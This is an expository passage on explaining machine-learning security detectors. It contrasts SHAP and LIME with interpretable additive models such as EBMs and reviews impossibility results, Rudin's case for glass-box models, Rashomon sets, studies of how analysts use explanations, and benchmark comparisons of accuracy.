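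Bordt and von Luxburg checked this by training a GAM with InterpretML and running Kernel SHAP on it with the default settings. The SHAP values lay almost exactly on the learned curve. If the email detector in the previous section had no pair term, SHAP would give +2.2 for domain age and +0.9 for the brand name, the same numbers the EBM already displays.

The match holds only if SHAP explains the log-odds score rather than the probability, and uses the same background data that was used for centring. With different background data, each feature's values shift by a constant.

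Conditional SHAP can give a different answer when features are correlated. Suppose a model uses domain age but not certificate age, and the two are always equal. Learning either one reveals the other, so conditional SHAP splits the 2.2 points evenly and gives 1.1 to certificate age, which the model never uses. Interventional SHAP gives domain age the full 2.2. Filom and colleagues call the interventional values true to the model and the conditional values true to the data. An analyst needs the interventional values to find out why a detector raised an alarm.

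### Two models with the same explanation

SHAP values become ambiguous when features interact. Suppose two detectors use the same two features, a recent domain (*x*₁) and a brand name in the address (*x*₂), each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. The features are independent, and each is present in half of the background emails. Model A scores 3 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Model B scores −1.5 + 2.25*x*₁ + 2.25*x*₂.

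| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both features | 3 | 3 |
| Score with one feature | 0 | 0.75 |
| Score with neither feature | 0 | −1.5 |
| Average score | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SHAP value of each feature when both are present | 1.125 | 1.125 |

In model A, learning that one feature is present raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1.5, and learning that the other is too raises it to 3. Each feature therefore adds 0.75 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, for an average of 1.125. In model B, each feature adds 1.125 in either order. An analyst looking at an email with both features would see identical explanations from the two detectors.

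If the alarm threshold is 0.5 and an attacker removes one of the features, model A's score falls to 0 and the email gets through, while model B's score falls to 0.75 and still raises an alarm. Both sets of SHAP values are correct, but they measure how far each feature moved the expected score from its average, not the effect of removing it. For model B, an analyst can calculate that effect from the feature's shape function, which is +1.125 when the feature is present and −1.125 when it is absent, a drop of 2.25. Model A has no such function, because the drop depends on the other feature. Glass-box and post-hoc explanations are therefore the same when the model is additive, but differ when it isn't.

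Additive models are not necessarily harder to evade. With a threshold of 1, removing one feature would defeat both detectors, but a model that scored 3 if either feature was present would still flag the input.

Any model can be written as a sum of single-feature effects, pair effects and larger interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg show that SHAP loses information about the interactions because it divides each one equally among the features involved. For the email with both features, model A has an effect of 0.75 for each feature and 0.75 for the pair. SHAP adds half of the pair effect to each feature and reports 1.125 for each. It also splits the pair terms of an EBM, so the SHAP values are less informative than the terms the EBM itself displays.

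One remedy is to report the interactions separately. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm for calculating them to any order in tree ensembles. Reporting them would distinguish model A from model B, although 30 features have 435 pairs to list. The other remedy is to plot a feature's SHAP values for many emails. In model A, a recent domain gets 1.125 when the brand name is present and 0.375 when it is absent, while in model B it always gets 1.125. Vertical scatter in the plot is a sign of interaction, but someone looking at a single alarm would not see it.

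LIME has a similar difficulty. Suppose a copy with one feature removed has weight *w* and a copy with both removed has weight *w*². LIME then gives each feature in model A a coefficient of 3/(1 + *w*), which ranges from almost 3 at a narrow width to 1.5 when all copies count equally. In model B the coefficient is always 2.25, so the two models get the same coefficients when *w* = 1/3. The quality of the fit would distinguish the models, because the linear model matches B exactly and A only roughly.

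*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) shows that this loss of information is general. It proves that conditional SHAP values can be used to answer every question about the models in a class if and only if those models have no interactions. The paper counts redundancy between correlated features as an interaction, so even some GAMs fail the condition, as the domain-age and certificate-age example suggests.

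Enouen and Liu propose training a GAM on the same data and checking whether it matches the black box's accuracy or can reproduce its predictions. If it does either, SHAP is generally trustworthy on that dataset. Otherwise, the black box probably relies on interactions that SHAP obscures. They found a large gap between the GAM and the black box in recognising bird species from photographs. The check is less reassuring for security, because an attacker can create combinations of features that are rare in the data. If nearly all emails had both features or neither, models A and B would almost always make the same decision at a threshold of 0.5, but they would respond differently when an attacker removed one feature.

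### The choice of background data

A SHAP value is relative to the background data. Model B gives an email with both features a score of 3 whatever the background, but the features' SHAP values change with it. If each feature is present in 10% of the background emails, as it might be in ordinary mail, each gets a SHAP value of 2.25 × 0.9, or about 2.03. If the background consists of known phishing emails and each feature is present in 90% of them, each value is 2.25 × 0.1, or about 0.23.

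Both answers are correct, because the features distinguish this email well from ordinary mail but poorly from other phishing. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and they propose a reporting checklist so that readers know which ones were made. An alarm screen could state the comparison in a few words, such as "compared with last month's clean mail". An EBM's contributions are also relative, because centring compares each one with the training average. But the difference between two points on a curve doesn't depend on the centring, and anyone can inspect the curve.

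Interventional SHAP can also generate impossible inputs because it fills in features separately. For example, it might combine an address length of nine characters with a long brand name inside the address. The detector has never learned from such inputs, so its scores for them are close to arbitrary, but those scores still count towards the explanation. Conditional SHAP is designed to avoid impossible combinations, but it can give credit to features the detector doesn't use, and it requires estimates of how all the features depend on one another.

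### When explanations disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these tools. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, for example about which features mattered most or whether a feature raised or lowered the output. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across different kinds of model. In a separate online study, they asked 24 data scientists how they resolved disagreements, and 86% of the responses were either arbitrary rules, such as preferring a favourite method, or admissions of not knowing.

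Some disagreement between SHAP and LIME arises because they measure different things. Suppose a linear model scores emails as 2*x*₁ + 1.5*x*₂, where the first feature is present in 80% of background emails and the second in 10%. For an email with both features, LIME's coefficients are 2 and 1.5, so it ranks the first feature higher. The SHAP values are 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 and 1.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.35, which reverses the order. Neither method has made an error. LIME's ranking shows which feature's removal would lower the score most, while SHAP's shows which feature most sets this email apart from the background in its effect on the score. An analyst can choose between them based on which of these she needs to know.

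*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the black box so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare analysts some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. For example, LIME and SHAP both rate the two features in model A as equally important, but neither shows that each feature is worthless without the other.

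### Impossibility results and the replies to them

Several theorems limit what attribution methods can do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that, like SHAP, have local accuracy and treat each feature of an additive model separately. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and must predict whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the score. If the model can be any member of a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, no prediction rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing, because the attribution also depends on the model's behaviour at background inputs far from the one being explained. Changing the model at those distant inputs can give the attribution any value without affecting the model's behaviour near the explained input.

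This can happen even with a single feature. Suppose a model's score rises with address length up to 80 characters and falls afterwards. At 96 characters the score may still be above average, so the attribution is positive even though a longer address would score lower. The +0.7 that the EBM gave for a 96-character address is ambiguous in the same way, but the EBM also provides a curve that shows whether the score rises or falls as the address gets longer.

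Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks, training ten on each of eight datasets. In almost all the experiments, SHAP performed close to random guessing at predicting the direction of a feature's effect and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably. The researchers recommend defining the question precisely and answering it by querying the model directly. For ten features and a model whose score cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false positives. Some security questions need far fewer. To learn whether an alarm depends on the brand name, an engineer can remove the name and score the email again, a single query that is enough to distinguish model A from model B.

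In another reply, *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the standard requirements behind such theorems are too restrictive. They keep only the requirement that the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. They define attributions for very simple functions and build up from there. In its simplest form, their method gives each feature the model's average output with that feature held fixed. For the email with both features, this is 1.5 in model A and 1.875 in model B, so the method distinguishes the two models. However, the attributions no longer have to add up to the score, and they still don't show what happens when a feature is removed.

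Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. Specifically, the models consistent with both the output and the explanation must form a less complex set than those consistent with the output alone, where complexity is the ability to fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. They suggest either restricting the model or adding to the explanation, for instance with a guarantee that it holds throughout a region around the input. Models A and B show why a restriction helps. An analyst who knows only the score and the SHAP values cannot predict the effect of removing a feature. If she also knows that the detector is additive and that each feature is present in half of the background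 emails, she can calculate that the score will fall by 2.25.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no overall ranking of a model's features can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning it places every feature above or below every other. If retraining with a different random seed can reverse whether domain age or certificate age matters more to the model, a faithful ranking must reverse too, so it isn't stable. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The argument also applies to readable models, including an EBM whenever retraining can reverse the order of two of its features.

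Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP importances over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order is uncertain. In their tests, this reduced reversals to below 1%. However, the averaged importances describe the group of models, while each alarm comes from the single model in use. If an organisation deploys the average of the 25 models as its detector, the averaged SHAP values for an individual alarm explain the detector's own score, because the SHAP values of an averaged score are the averages of the separate models' SHAP values.

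## Why build an interpretable model instead of explaining an opaque one?

The best-known argument for glass-box models is in Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). It makes four main claims:

- A simple explanation of a complicated model must sometimes be wrong.
- Opaque models hide errors in their data.
- On structured data, meaning rows and columns of meaningful features, interpretable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes.
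- There is a mathematical reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist.

If all four claims are true, an organisation that works with structured data gains little by deploying a black box and explaining it afterwards. Rudin's examples come mostly from criminal justice, medicine, finance and electricity supply. Security detection involves rarer events and opponents who adapt, so the claims may not hold there.

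### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin first argues that if an explanation matched the black box on every input, the organisation could use the explanation instead. Any less faithful explanation is wrong on some inputs. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

This argument works well against surrogate models, which imitate a black box. If an engineer fits a short decision tree to a phishing detector and the two agree on 90% of emails, she can run both on any email and ignore the tree when they disagree, which limits the harm. It is much harder to notice when the tree gives the right output for the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their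 model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and a linear model might use race to compensate for non-linear effects it cannot represent. Similarly, a surrogate could match a detector's outputs almost perfectly by testing the age of a site's certificate when the detector really tests the age of its domain.

An engineer can measure a detector's recall and false positive rate without any explanation, and a poor explanation may reflect a flaw only in the surrogate that produced it. Rudin's conclusion that a poor explanation also reduces trust in the model therefore doesn't follow.

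The dilemma also doesn't apply to exact SHAP values, which are correct statements about average scores, not imitations of the detector. But Rudin also objects that a correct explanation can leave out too much, and this does apply to SHAP. Her example is saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced an image classifier. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. Similarly, models A and B had identical SHAP values but respond differently when an attacker removes a feature. A short account of a complicated model is therefore likely to be either wrong in places or incomplete. A list of an EBM's top two terms is incomplete too, but the analyst can look up the rest.

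Missing details matter most when the reader knows something that the model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not realise this. With a transparent score, they could see the omission and adjust for it. An analyst can do the same with an additive detector. An EBM gave the example email a score of 1.7, which included 2.2 points for its two-day-old domain and 0.5 for the combination of a recent domain and a brand name. If the analyst knows that the brand moved to a new domain this week, she can subtract both, which leaves −1.0, or a probability of 0.27. A tree ensemble has no separate terms for her to subtract, although she could rescore the email with an older domain if her tools allow it.

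### Errors hidden in the data

To support the claim about data errors, Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the images. The word identifies the type of X-ray machine, so the network could have failed at a hospital with different equipment. Rudin adds that explaining the black box would also have revealed this problem. LIME did reveal a similar flaw in the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host". The example therefore supports inspecting models, whether by building interpretable ones or by explaining opaque ones.

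A glass-box model makes inspection more systematic because the engineer can examine every curve instead of choosing which inputs to explain. In a tutorial, Nadeem and colleagues used post-hoc methods to debug a black-box detector of network attacks. Some explanations were helpful, but others could have misled the designer. Rudin points out that adding an explanation to a black box gives engineers two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

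But a readable model reveals an error only if its curves can take the right shape. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained several kinds of GAM on intensive-care records. One feature was a measure of how well a patient's lungs passed oxygen into the blood. Staff usually didn't measure this in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. An EBM showed a sharp drop in predicted risk at exactly that value, which strongly suggested that the gaps had been filled this way. A GAM made of splines could not bend sharply enough to show the drop, and its curve was distorted between 300 and 600. If someone filled in unknown domain ages with the average, an EBM might show a similar sharp change at that value, while a smoother model could hide it.

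Rudin also argues that complicated models make input errors more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain an error. But an additive model with 130 features would have the same problem, so this is an argument for using fewer features. Software fills in a detector's features, but errors still occur, for example when a domain lookup fails.

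### Does readability cost accuracy?

Many researchers assume that interpretable models are less accurate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a review of the field, describes GAMs as the standard choice in some communities even though they perform worse than more complex models. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) claims that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model.

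Rudin's evidence includes a model with three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. The organisers of a 2018 credit risk competition asked for a black box with an explanation, but interpretable models performed as well as black boxes, and an additive model won a prize. In a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains.

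The New York result shows the value of understanding a model's mistakes, but a team that found the same data problems with SHAP could have corrected the data and trained a black box on it. The other two examples concern human behaviour that no model predicts very well. Many detectors operate at much lower error rates, where tiny differences matter. The imaginary email filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean mail is 99.90% accurate. An interpretable replacement with the same recall that wrongly flagged 0.2% would still be 99.80% accurate, but precision would fall from 15% to 8%, and analysts would have about 1,000 more false alarms per million emails.

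Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would make organisations that introduce black boxes report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A company buying an email filter could ask its supplier for the same comparison, preferably as precision at a fixed recall.

### The Rashomon set

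Rudin's mathematical argument uses the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as

*R*(θ) = {*f* ∈ *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ}.

*F* is the class of models under consideration, *L*(*f*) is model *f*'s average loss on the training data, *f*\* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is the tolerance. The Rashomon ratio is the share of *F* that belongs to the Rashomon set.

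The idea is that if many different models are about equally good, at least one of them is probably simple. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If a share *r* of the complex models is good, the chance that none of *n* simple models is good is about (1 − *r*)^*n*. With *r* = 1% and *n* = 500, this chance is 0.7%, so a good simple model almost certainly exists. With *r* = 0.01% and the same *n*, the chance that none is good rises to 95%.

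Simple models are not really a random sample, so the paper also gives more natural conditions. If every complex model has a simple one close to it, and similar models have similar losses, then a large enough Rashomon set must contain a simple model.

GAMs do not always meet the first of these conditions. Suppose a filter checks whether the sender's displayed name belongs to a colleague and whether the address is internal:

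| Colleague's name | Internal address | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | ordinary internal mail |
| no | no | ordinary outside mail |
| yes | no | impersonation of a colleague |
| no | yes | misuse of an internal account |

A GAM without pair terms cannot flag both suspicious cases and clear both ordinary ones. The two ordinary scores have the same sum as the two suspicious scores, because each sum includes every contribution exactly once. If both suspicious scores are above the threshold, at least one ordinary score must be too. This task could therefore have millions of accurate neural networks and still have no accurate GAM without pair terms. Adding a single pair term would solve the problem.

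The result also depends on the choice of loss *L*. If *L* is the plain error rate, a program that never raises an alarm is 99.98% accurate on the imaginary inbox, so it belongs to the Rashomon set of any detector class that includes it, at any reasonable tolerance. The program is fully interpretable but useless, because it catches no attacks. When attacks are rare, the loss has to give much more weight to missed attacks.

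Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the key assumption of their guarantee, because it concerns performance on future data. They suggest an indirect test, which is to train several different kinds of model. If these perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats this as a rule of thumb. In all 52 public datasets they examined, the lowest training error fell at first as they allowed more complex models, then levelled off, after which the Rashomon ratio shrank. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) likewise found higher ratios for simpler decision trees and linear models across 19 datasets.

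Even if a good simple model exists, it can be hard to find. CORELS, the algorithm that produced the three-rule model, minimises the share of misclassified examples plus a penalty λ for each rule. The general problem is computationally hard, but CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute. When attacks are rare, too large a penalty can exclude useful rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the examples to be included. If 0.02% of the emails in an inbox are phishing, even a rule that caught all of them with no false alarms would be left out.

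### Equally accurate models with different curves

A large Rashomon set can contain many readable models that contradict one another. Chang and colleagues trained different kinds of GAM on the COMPAS data and got similar accuracy from them. A spline model showed a strong effect of race, while a greedy version of the EBM, which always boosts the most useful feature next, showed none. Each set of curves is faithful to its model, so one cannot tell from the curves alone whether the data contain racial bias.

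The greedy version relies on a few strong features, which absorb the effects of features correlated with them. This can hurt small groups. On the COMPAS data, its loss was 0.5% higher than the standard EBM's overall but 6% higher for Asian defendants, though that second figure is very uncertain because there were only 31 of them. On census data, the loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for a group of 271 people. A phishing detector trained this way might neglect a feature that matters only for a rare type of attack. The researchers recommend tree-based GAMs that spread weight over more features, such as the standard EBM. InterpretML's current default takes occasional greedy steps, so it may fall between the two versions they tested.

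Another approach is to study all the good models together. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, divide each feature into fixed bins, which turns a GAM into a list of numbers *w*, one per bin plus a constant. The lists whose loss is below a limit, for example 1% above the minimum, form a convex region. The method finds a large ellipsoid that fits almost entirely inside that region,

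(*w* − *c*)ᵀ*Q*(*w* − *c*) ≤ 1,

where *c* is the centre and the matrix *Q* sets the shape. Software can then answer questions about all the models in the ellipsoid without training each one.

For example, if domain age and certificate age are almost always equal, the good models lie in a long, thin ellipse, because only the sum of the two contributions matters. Zhong and colleagues report a range of importance for each feature. Here both ranges would start near zero, so an engineer could drop either feature from the detector, though not necessarily both. In a diabetes dataset, by contrast, blood glucose was the most important feature in all the good models.

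They also looked at the drop in the intensive-care data. Of 10,000 sampled models, 7,012 had a drop at that point, but some of the others had a jump. Only about one patient in 8,000 fell into that bin, so the curve could change greatly there with little effect on the loss. That small number is hard to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' explanation, since filling gaps with an average should put many patients at the same value. The two teams may have prepared the data differently.

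The ellipsoid also helps people choose a model that fits what they know. An engineer might want the suspicion score never to rise as a domain gets older. In the diabetes data, finding a good model with a similar restriction on the blood-pressure curve took 0.04 seconds. If a requested curve would make the model too inaccurate, the software finds the closest acceptable one, a safeguard that manual editing lacks.

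Black boxes have the same ambiguity, since equally accurate neural networks can rely on different features, but it is harder to see.

### Where post-hoc explanation is still needed

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for data with meaningful features, but some detectors work on raw files, text or images. The 4,096th byte of a program has no fixed meaning across files, so an analyst would learn nothing from a shape function for it. Engineers can extract readable features, such as the system functions a program calls, but a neural network may find useful patterns that aren't captured by these features.

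For images, Rudin suggests networks that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes. One such network classifies a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with those of known species and adding up the weighted similarities. So far these networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. A person can read the sum, but the network also learns how to measure similarity, which is harder to read. A malware analyst might learn that a block of code resembles a known sample without learning why the network considers them similar.

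Many organisations also have detectors that they bought or cannot quickly replace. Rudin's proposals could influence their next purchase, but analysts still need to understand today's alarms, and a post-hoc method may be the only way to explain them.

An approximate reason may also be good enough for triage, where the analyst decides which alarms to investigate first, because she will check the evidence before acting. But a wrong reason does more harm when the alarm is real. The imaginary email filter raised 1,000 false alarms and 180 real ones. If a tenth of the explanations are misleading, about 100 accompany false alarms and mostly waste time. Another 18 accompany real attacks, and an analyst who dismisses one of those alarms lets the attack through.

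Some defenders of black boxes add that secrecy makes models harder to game. Rudin replies that gaming a well-designed model should produce real improvement, as when people raise their credit scores by becoming better borrowers. This reply doesn't work for security, because a phisher who waits for a domain to age gets a lower risk score but is no less of a threat.

### What people do with explanations

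The argument for glass-box models assumes that people make better decisions when they can see how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments. Some had no model, while the rest saw predictions from a linear model that had two or eight features and either showed or hid its weights. All four versions gave the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour between them came from the presentation.

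People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions significantly more closely, even though the model was usually more accurate than they were. The last two apartments in the test were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these errors.

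The second experiment replicated the results with lower prices. In the third, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights corrected the errors better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights. The researchers think the extra detail distracted people from the apartments themselves. For an alarm screen, this suggests showing the analyst the email and anything unusual about it before the list of contributions. However, the participants were not experts, and the experiments did not compare a glass-box model with SHAP or LIME.

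A GAM's curves may be harder to read than a few weights. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) notes that the curves range from smooth lines to jagged steps, depending on the training method and settings, and that some are harder to interpret than others. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) points out that much GAM research assumes, sometimes too optimistically, that people can understand any one-feature function by plotting it.

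Hand-written detection rules show that a readable detector can still be hard to understand. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, including analysts, engineers, developers and managers, for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Most found machine-learning tools hard to use, and several preferred rules because they could trace an alarm back to the rule that caused it. But rules were hard to interpret when they were complex or someone else had written them. One manager said people would look for a rule's author to ask what the rule meant. An EBM could cause the same problem if only the engineer understands its feature names.

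The researchers also described four kinds of explanation to the 18 participants. Fifteen thought highlighted features would be helpful, 16 chose similar past examples, 16 the object's history, and 14 a confidence score. Two thought none of them would meet their needs. Participants also wanted information that an explanation of the score would not contain, such as who was attacking and which addresses to block. Some worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Participants were also very concerned about false alarms, which they said could make customers abandon a tool. These were opinions about examples, so they do not show whether the explanations would improve anyone's decisions.

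Tests with working analysts have been less encouraging. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which analysts made little use of a deployed explanation tool and were no more accurate with it. It also cites Rastogi and colleagues, who found that generic explanations often fail analysts working under time pressure. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) identifies three persistent obstacles: poor integration with other tools, explanations that don't match security concepts, and delays during live investigations. A glass-box model avoids the delay of running a separate explanation method but doesn't remove the first two obstacles.

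Analysts may also need time to benefit from explanations. In interviews for *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), one fraud analyst said the explanations pointed to data worth examining. Another read and double-checked each explanation, and expected to work faster only after coming to trust them.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) found that the style of explanation affected analysts' accuracy, their workload, and how well their trust matched the system's reliability. It recommends counterfactuals for experienced analysts. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have altered the result, such as "this email would not have raised an alarm if the domain were a month older". Rudin considers counterfactuals insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because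 they don't show how to combine the score with outside information. Counterfactuals don't require a glass-box model, although an EBM's tables make them easy to calculate.

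## How much accuracy does an additive model give up on tabular data?

When Microsoft released its EBM software in 2019, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues compared it with other classifiers on five datasets. It matched or beat random forests and boosted trees on most of them, but five datasets are too few for a general conclusion. In more recent benchmarks, well-tuned boosted trees have a small average lead over EBMs in classification and a larger one in regression. Tabular foundation models, which did not exist in 2019, are well ahead of both.

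An EBM can be less accurate because it has too few pair terms or none, because the data contain interactions among three or more features, or because the engineer kept the model small so that people could read it. Benchmarks often don't separate these causes.

### EBMs and boosted trees on 40 datasets

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) tested six kinds of model, including EBMs and two widely used forms of boosted trees (LightGBM and XGBoost), on 40 yes-or-no classification tasks.

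| | EBM | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank among the six models | 2.75 | 2.80 | 3.20 |
| Mean AUC on 24 real datasets | 0.9080 | 0.9094 | 0.9079 |
| Mean AUC on 16 synthetic datasets | 0.9350 | 0.9295 | 0.9301 |

The EBM had a higher AUC than LightGBM on 20 datasets and a lower one on 19, with one tie. A Wilcoxon test, which considers both the direction and the size of the differences, gave a p-value of 0.78 for this comparison and 0.61 for the EBM against XGBoost. Neither difference is close to statistically significant, although a test on 40 datasets could easily miss a small difference.

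Krishnamoorthy chose each model's settings without using the test data but searched only a few values, so the results compare lightly tuned models of both kinds. XGBoost could have 100 or 200 trees with a depth of 3 or 4. It usually did best with the larger values, so it might have improved with even larger ones. The EBM could have only five pair terms and at most 64 bins per feature, far below the software's current defaults.

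The EBM's lead on the synthetic data comes almost entirely from one dataset, which has two pairwise interactions among 100 features. On that dataset, the EBM had an AUC of 0.956 and LightGBM had 0.870. Across the other 15 synthetic datasets, the two models' averages are practically equal. Still, the result on that one dataset shows that an additive structure can help. Boosted trees have to find an interaction through a sequence of tests on single features, while the EBM's screening method, FAST, examines every pair directly. FAST did better here than Lou and colleagues' earlier tests with 100 features would suggest, perhaps because only two pairs mattered.

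The positive class makes up at least 11.7% of each of the 40 datasets, so none of them resembles an inbox in which 2 emails in 10,000 are phishing.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared nine interpretable methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 classification datasets. EBMs ranked clearly first in regression and had a slight advantage in classification, where most of the other methods were hard to separate. This is good evidence for choosing an EBM over another interpretable model, but the study included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy, if any, an EBM loses relative to boosted trees. Billa and colleagues also cite an evaluation of GAMs by Kruschel and colleagues, which they describe as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though on a narrower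 set of datasets.

### Why average ranks can hide large losses

Ranking models shows their order but not how far apart they are. Suppose model A beats model B by 0.001 AUC on nine datasets and loses by 0.2 on a tenth. Model A has the better average rank, 1.1 against 1.9, but its mean AUC is about 0.019 lower, and it would be a much worse choice for data like the tenth dataset.

Krishnamoorthy's results show a milder version of this. On a dataset of chess positions, the EBM came fourth of six but was only 0.003 behind the best model. On a dataset of wine ratings, it came third but was 0.053 behind, with an AUC of 0.857 against LightGBM's 0.910. This means the EBM put 14.3% of the pairs of one positive and one negative example in the wrong order, while LightGBM put 9.0% in the wrong order.

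| Dataset | Examples | EBM | LightGBM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 0.857 | 0.910 | −0.053 |
| Speech sounds | 5,404 | 0.926 | 0.961 | −0.035 |
| Gamma-ray telescope | 19,020 | 0.918 | 0.938 | −0.020 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.895 | 0.879 | +0.016 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.829 | 0.810 | +0.019 |
| Hepatitis | 155 | 0.843 | 0.781 | +0.062 |

The EBM's largest losses are on datasets with thousands of examples, while its largest gains on real data are on small medical ones. A restricted model has fewer chances to fit noise when data is scarce, but with more data, boosted trees can use effects it cannot represent. Results on the small datasets are also the least certain, since a test portion of the hepatitis data has only about 31 patients.

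Some of these losses may come from the EBM's limit on feature pairs rather than from additivity itself. The wine data have 11 features and therefore 55 possible pairs, of which this EBM could use five. InterpretML's default would now allow 33.

### EBMs against tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a large black-box neural network pretrained on a huge number of tables, often synthetic ones. To use it on a new task, an engineer gives it the labelled examples together with the new rows, and it predicts the missing labels without further training.

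*TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 51 datasets that researchers keep updating with new models. It gives each model an Elo rating based on how often that model beats the others on a dataset. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of about 91%, and the scale sets an untuned random forest at 1,000.

In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the full rankings as of the end of October 2026. Their own foundation model is one of the 99 entries. In the table below, a "tuned" entry combines several versions of the model with different settings.

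| Model | Elo, 38 classification datasets | Elo, 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,929 | 2,269 |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1,400 | 1,521 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| EBM, tuned | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| EBM, default settings | 1,245 | 1,043 |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,225 | 1,212 |
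| LightGBM, default settings | 1,185 | 1,233 |
| Linear model, tuned | 1,070 | 435 |

In classification, these ratings imply that a tuned EBM would beat tuned LightGBM on about one dataset in three and would beat LimiX-2 on about one in 38. With default settings, the EBM is slightly ahead of both LightGBM and XGBoost, so boosted trees seem to gain more from tuning. That may help explain why Krishnamoorthy's narrow search found no difference. In regression, a tuned EBM would beat tuned CatBoost only about 11% of the time, though the margin of error is wide because there are only 13 datasets.

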